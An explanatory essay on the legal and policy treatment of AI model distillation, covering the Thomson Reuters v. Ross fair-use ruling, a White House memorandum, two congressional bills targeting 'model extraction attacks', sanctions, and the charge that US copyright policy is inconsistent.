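Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Ross's system took a question in plain language and found relevant passages among about ten million court opinions. To train it, Ross hired a company to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The memo writers based many questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a case. The "great" passages were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

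These memos resemble a chatbot log used for distillation, since both pair requests with good answers and both draw on a competitor's work. The main difference is that Westlaw's human editors wrote the headnotes.

On 29 September, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the lower court's ruling against Ross in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that copying 2,243 of them was not fair use. American courts weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair. The table compares the court's findings with a hypothetical case in which a commercial chatbot is trained on a competitor's replies and copyright protects those replies.

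| Factor | Ross and the headnotes | A chatbot trained on a competitor's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Very similar to Westlaw's, against Ross | Very similar, against the developer |
| Type of work copied | Published and largely factual, slightly for Ross | Depends on the reply; facts help the developer, stories don't |
| Amount copied | More than Ross needed, against Ross | Whole replies, probably against the developer |
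| Effect on the market | Ross was building a substitute, against Ross | A competing chatbot is also a substitute, against the developer |

Ross had argued that its customers saw only court opinions, not the headnotes. The court accepted that training was an intermediate step but called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). A transformative use has a new purpose, but both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law.

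Ross also argued that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's headnotes. The court answered that Ross could have written its questions from the free court opinions and had used the headnotes because they were easier (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). A developer could similarly regenerate a log's replies with an open-weight model, so a court might not accept that the developer had needed the commercial model's replies.

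How a company gets the text can also count against it. Brinsa describes a footnote in the opinion about Ross's attempts to get into Westlaw, including one with an investor's login and another in which an employee posed as a lawyer working alone. The court wrote that, so far as good faith still matters in fair use, this counted against Ross. On appeal, Ross didn't dispute that it was responsible for what its contractors had copied. A developer that hires people to collect replies could likewise be held responsible for what they copy.

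### How far the ruling applies to generated text

The ruling against Ross doesn't help a provider whose replies have no copyright. Fair use is a defence to a claim of infringement, so a court doesn't need to consider it when nobody owns copyright in the copied text. Ross would have had a much stronger defence if a machine had written the headnotes without any human contribution.

The ruling is more relevant to text that people wrote, such as users' prompts. If the example log contains the opening of a user's short story, the developer has a better fair-use argument than Ross had, because a general chatbot doesn't serve the same purpose as the story or replace it in the market. The argument would be weaker if the log also contained expert answers that a competitor had paid people to write and the developer used them to build the same kind of assistant.

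The Third Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in only a few places, mainly Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. The court also noted that Ross's system didn't generate text. Even so, lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in generative AI cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), a blog post from the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, is more confident and takes the ruling as a warning to AI companies.

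OpenAI and Anthropic, which object to distillation, have both had to defend their own training on copyrighted text. A broad reading of the Ross ruling could hurt them more than it helps, because it would strengthen authors' lawsuits against them without giving the companies copyright in their models' replies.

### The White House memorandum

The American government has concentrated on foreign companies, which private lawsuits have trouble reaching. In its memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns with AI companies, help them develop defences, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that the State Department sent a formal message to Beijing the next day.

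The memorandum imposes no penalties. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo from a research institute, criticises it for not specifying which legal powers the government would use and for not connecting distillation with export controls on advanced chips, which a company needs to train on the replies it collects.

Companies could do more by sharing details of suspicious accounts with one another, but competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. According to Just Security, uncertainty about this risk has limited cooperation within the Frontier Model Forum. In 2014, the government dealt with a similar problem by stating that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. A similar statement about sharing information on distillation would take less work and time than a new sanctions law.

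### Two bills in Congress

Two bills would go further than the memorandum. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, is in the House of Representatives. Its Senate counterpart is the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced. Both bills would have the Commerce Department identify foreign companies that have carried out a "model extraction attack" and publish a list of them.

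| | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, which restricts American exports to a company | Officials vote on whether to add the company | Officials must add the company |
| Blocking the company's property and transactions | The president may do this | The president must do this |
| Room for negotiation | Built into both decisions | The president can waive penalties by certifying that this is in the national interest |
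| Progress recorded | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 in April 2026 | Introduced and sent to committee |

Just Security prefers the discretion in the House bill because it would let the president offer to hold back sanctions if a company stopped its campaign. The waiver in the Senate bill would leave some room for such an offer, but the president would first have to send Congress a written justification. At the stages shown in the table, both bills still had to pass the House and Senate.

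The BLADE Act defines an attack broadly. The definition covers anyone who, without permission, extracts a closed model's capabilities to train another model, if they get around access controls, use false credentials, or break terms that specifically ban this use of the model's outputs. Any one of the three is enough, so a customer who paid under their real name could qualify by breaking such terms.

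The bill applies only to foreign persons, but these don't have to be Chinese. A French start-up that trained a chatbot on ChatGPT's replies in breach of OpenAI's terms would meet the definition, while an American company that did the same wouldn't. A provider could also change what counts as an attack by rewriting its terms, which is a lot of power to give a private company when the penalty is government sanctions.

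The bill lets officials infer a company's purpose from the volume and timing of its requests, its use of coordinated accounts, and its focus on particular skills. These are reasonable signs, but a company testing a new model could produce some of them. The government should therefore look for evidence that the company trained on the outputs before it imposes sanctions that could cut the company off from American customers and suppliers.

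### Sanctions and China's response

Even without either bill, the government can add companies to the Entity List, and the president can use emergency powers to impose sanctions. A 2022 law also provides for sanctions over significant trade secret theft. IAPS wants H.R. 8283 to declare that companies found to have carried out extraction attacks have engaged in such theft. That declaration would avoid the problem OpenEvidence faced in court.

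In July 2026, American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, and China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations. The agencies' September advisory named six Chinese companies, but an advisory can't impose sanctions.

Sanctions would also affect people who took no part in the distillation. Many American companies have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and Just Security warns that blocking a model's developer would raise hard questions for these companies. An MIT licence permits a company to use the model under copyright law, but it doesn't exempt the company from sanctions. Anyone choosing a Chinese teacher model to regenerate a log's replies should check whether its developer is on a sanctions list, especially before paying the developer for access.

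### The charge of inconsistency

On 1 September 2026, a week before the agencies' advisory, the Justice Department told a federal court in New York that training on copyrighted text is fair use. The government isn't a party to the case, which combines claims against OpenAI by the *New York Times* and other publishers, but gave its view in a statement of interest. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that the government can't defend American companies' training on other people's writing while condemning Chinese companies for training on American models' outputs.

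The Justice Department mainly argued that a language model uses text to learn statistical patterns, a very different purpose from entertaining or informing a reader. Sag (2026) broadly agrees in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight — and Mostly Gets It Right*. The department also argued that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition as such. If a chatbot helps someone write a new novel, an author can't object just because the novel competes for readers.

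Both arguments could help a company accused of distillation. A student model also learns patterns from text, and a provider's main complaint is that the student will compete with it. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot trained on another chatbot's replies has nearly the same purpose as the original, and the Ross ruling suggests that this matters. But that objection depends on copyright, which authors have in their writing and providers usually don't have in generated replies, so authors have the stronger case on property rights alone.

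The filing and the advisory may not reflect a single considered policy. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that the filing surprised key agencies, which would explain the conflict between the two documents but not resolve it. Sag points out that the judge in the OpenAI case is free to disregard the filing.

### Whether deception, contract and security explain the difference

The best defence of the government's position is that it objects to companies that lie to get access, break a promise, or strengthen a foreign rival, not to training itself. The table applies these tests to five cases.

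| Case | Deception? | Broken promise? | Foreign rival? | Government's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company uses thousands of false accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agencies condemn it; BLADE Act would require sanctions |
| French start-up pays under its real name and trains a chatbot | No | Yes | Perhaps | BLADE Act would require sanctions |
| American company does the same | No | Yes | No | BLADE Act wouldn't apply |
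| American researcher trains on conversations that users published | No | Probably not | No | BLADE Act wouldn't apply |
| American AI company copies articles from a website whose terms forbid it | No | Possibly | No | Justice Department defends training on copyrighted text as fair use |

The most convincing distinction is whether the user deceived the provider. A company can reasonably refuse to deal with somebody who lies about their identity or location, whatever the law says about the text. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a judge made a similar distinction for books, holding that Anthropic's training on them was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. If the government applied this distinction to everyone, it could punish the use of false accounts without claiming that training on the replies was theft.

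The contract argument is weaker, because many websites also have terms that forbid automated copying. Someone who clicks "I agree" when opening an account has made a clearer promise than someone who only visits a page, but the *Times* could ask why OpenAI's terms deserve the government's help and the newspaper's don't. The third row of the table shows another problem. Musk testified that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, and the BLADE Act would leave OpenAI to bring an ordinary lawsuit over it.

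Security explains why the government treats American and Chinese companies differently. A country can try to keep a rival from gaining military or hacking abilities even when nobody has infringed a copyright. But this argument applies only to models and abilities that matter for security. It can't justify sanctions on a French company that trained a recipe assistant, and it doesn't make a provider the owner of its model's replies.

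The Justice Department, by contrast, cited security as a reason to allow unlicensed training when it defended fair use. It argued that making American companies license all their training text would give an advantage to foreign adversaries that face no such requirement. The two positions are consistent as industrial policy, since both help American AI companies compete with Chinese ones, but they don't amount to a consistent rule about when one party may train on another's text. Such a rule would apply the same penalties for false accounts to American and foreign companies, and would give a chatbot's replies no more protection than a journalist's articles.
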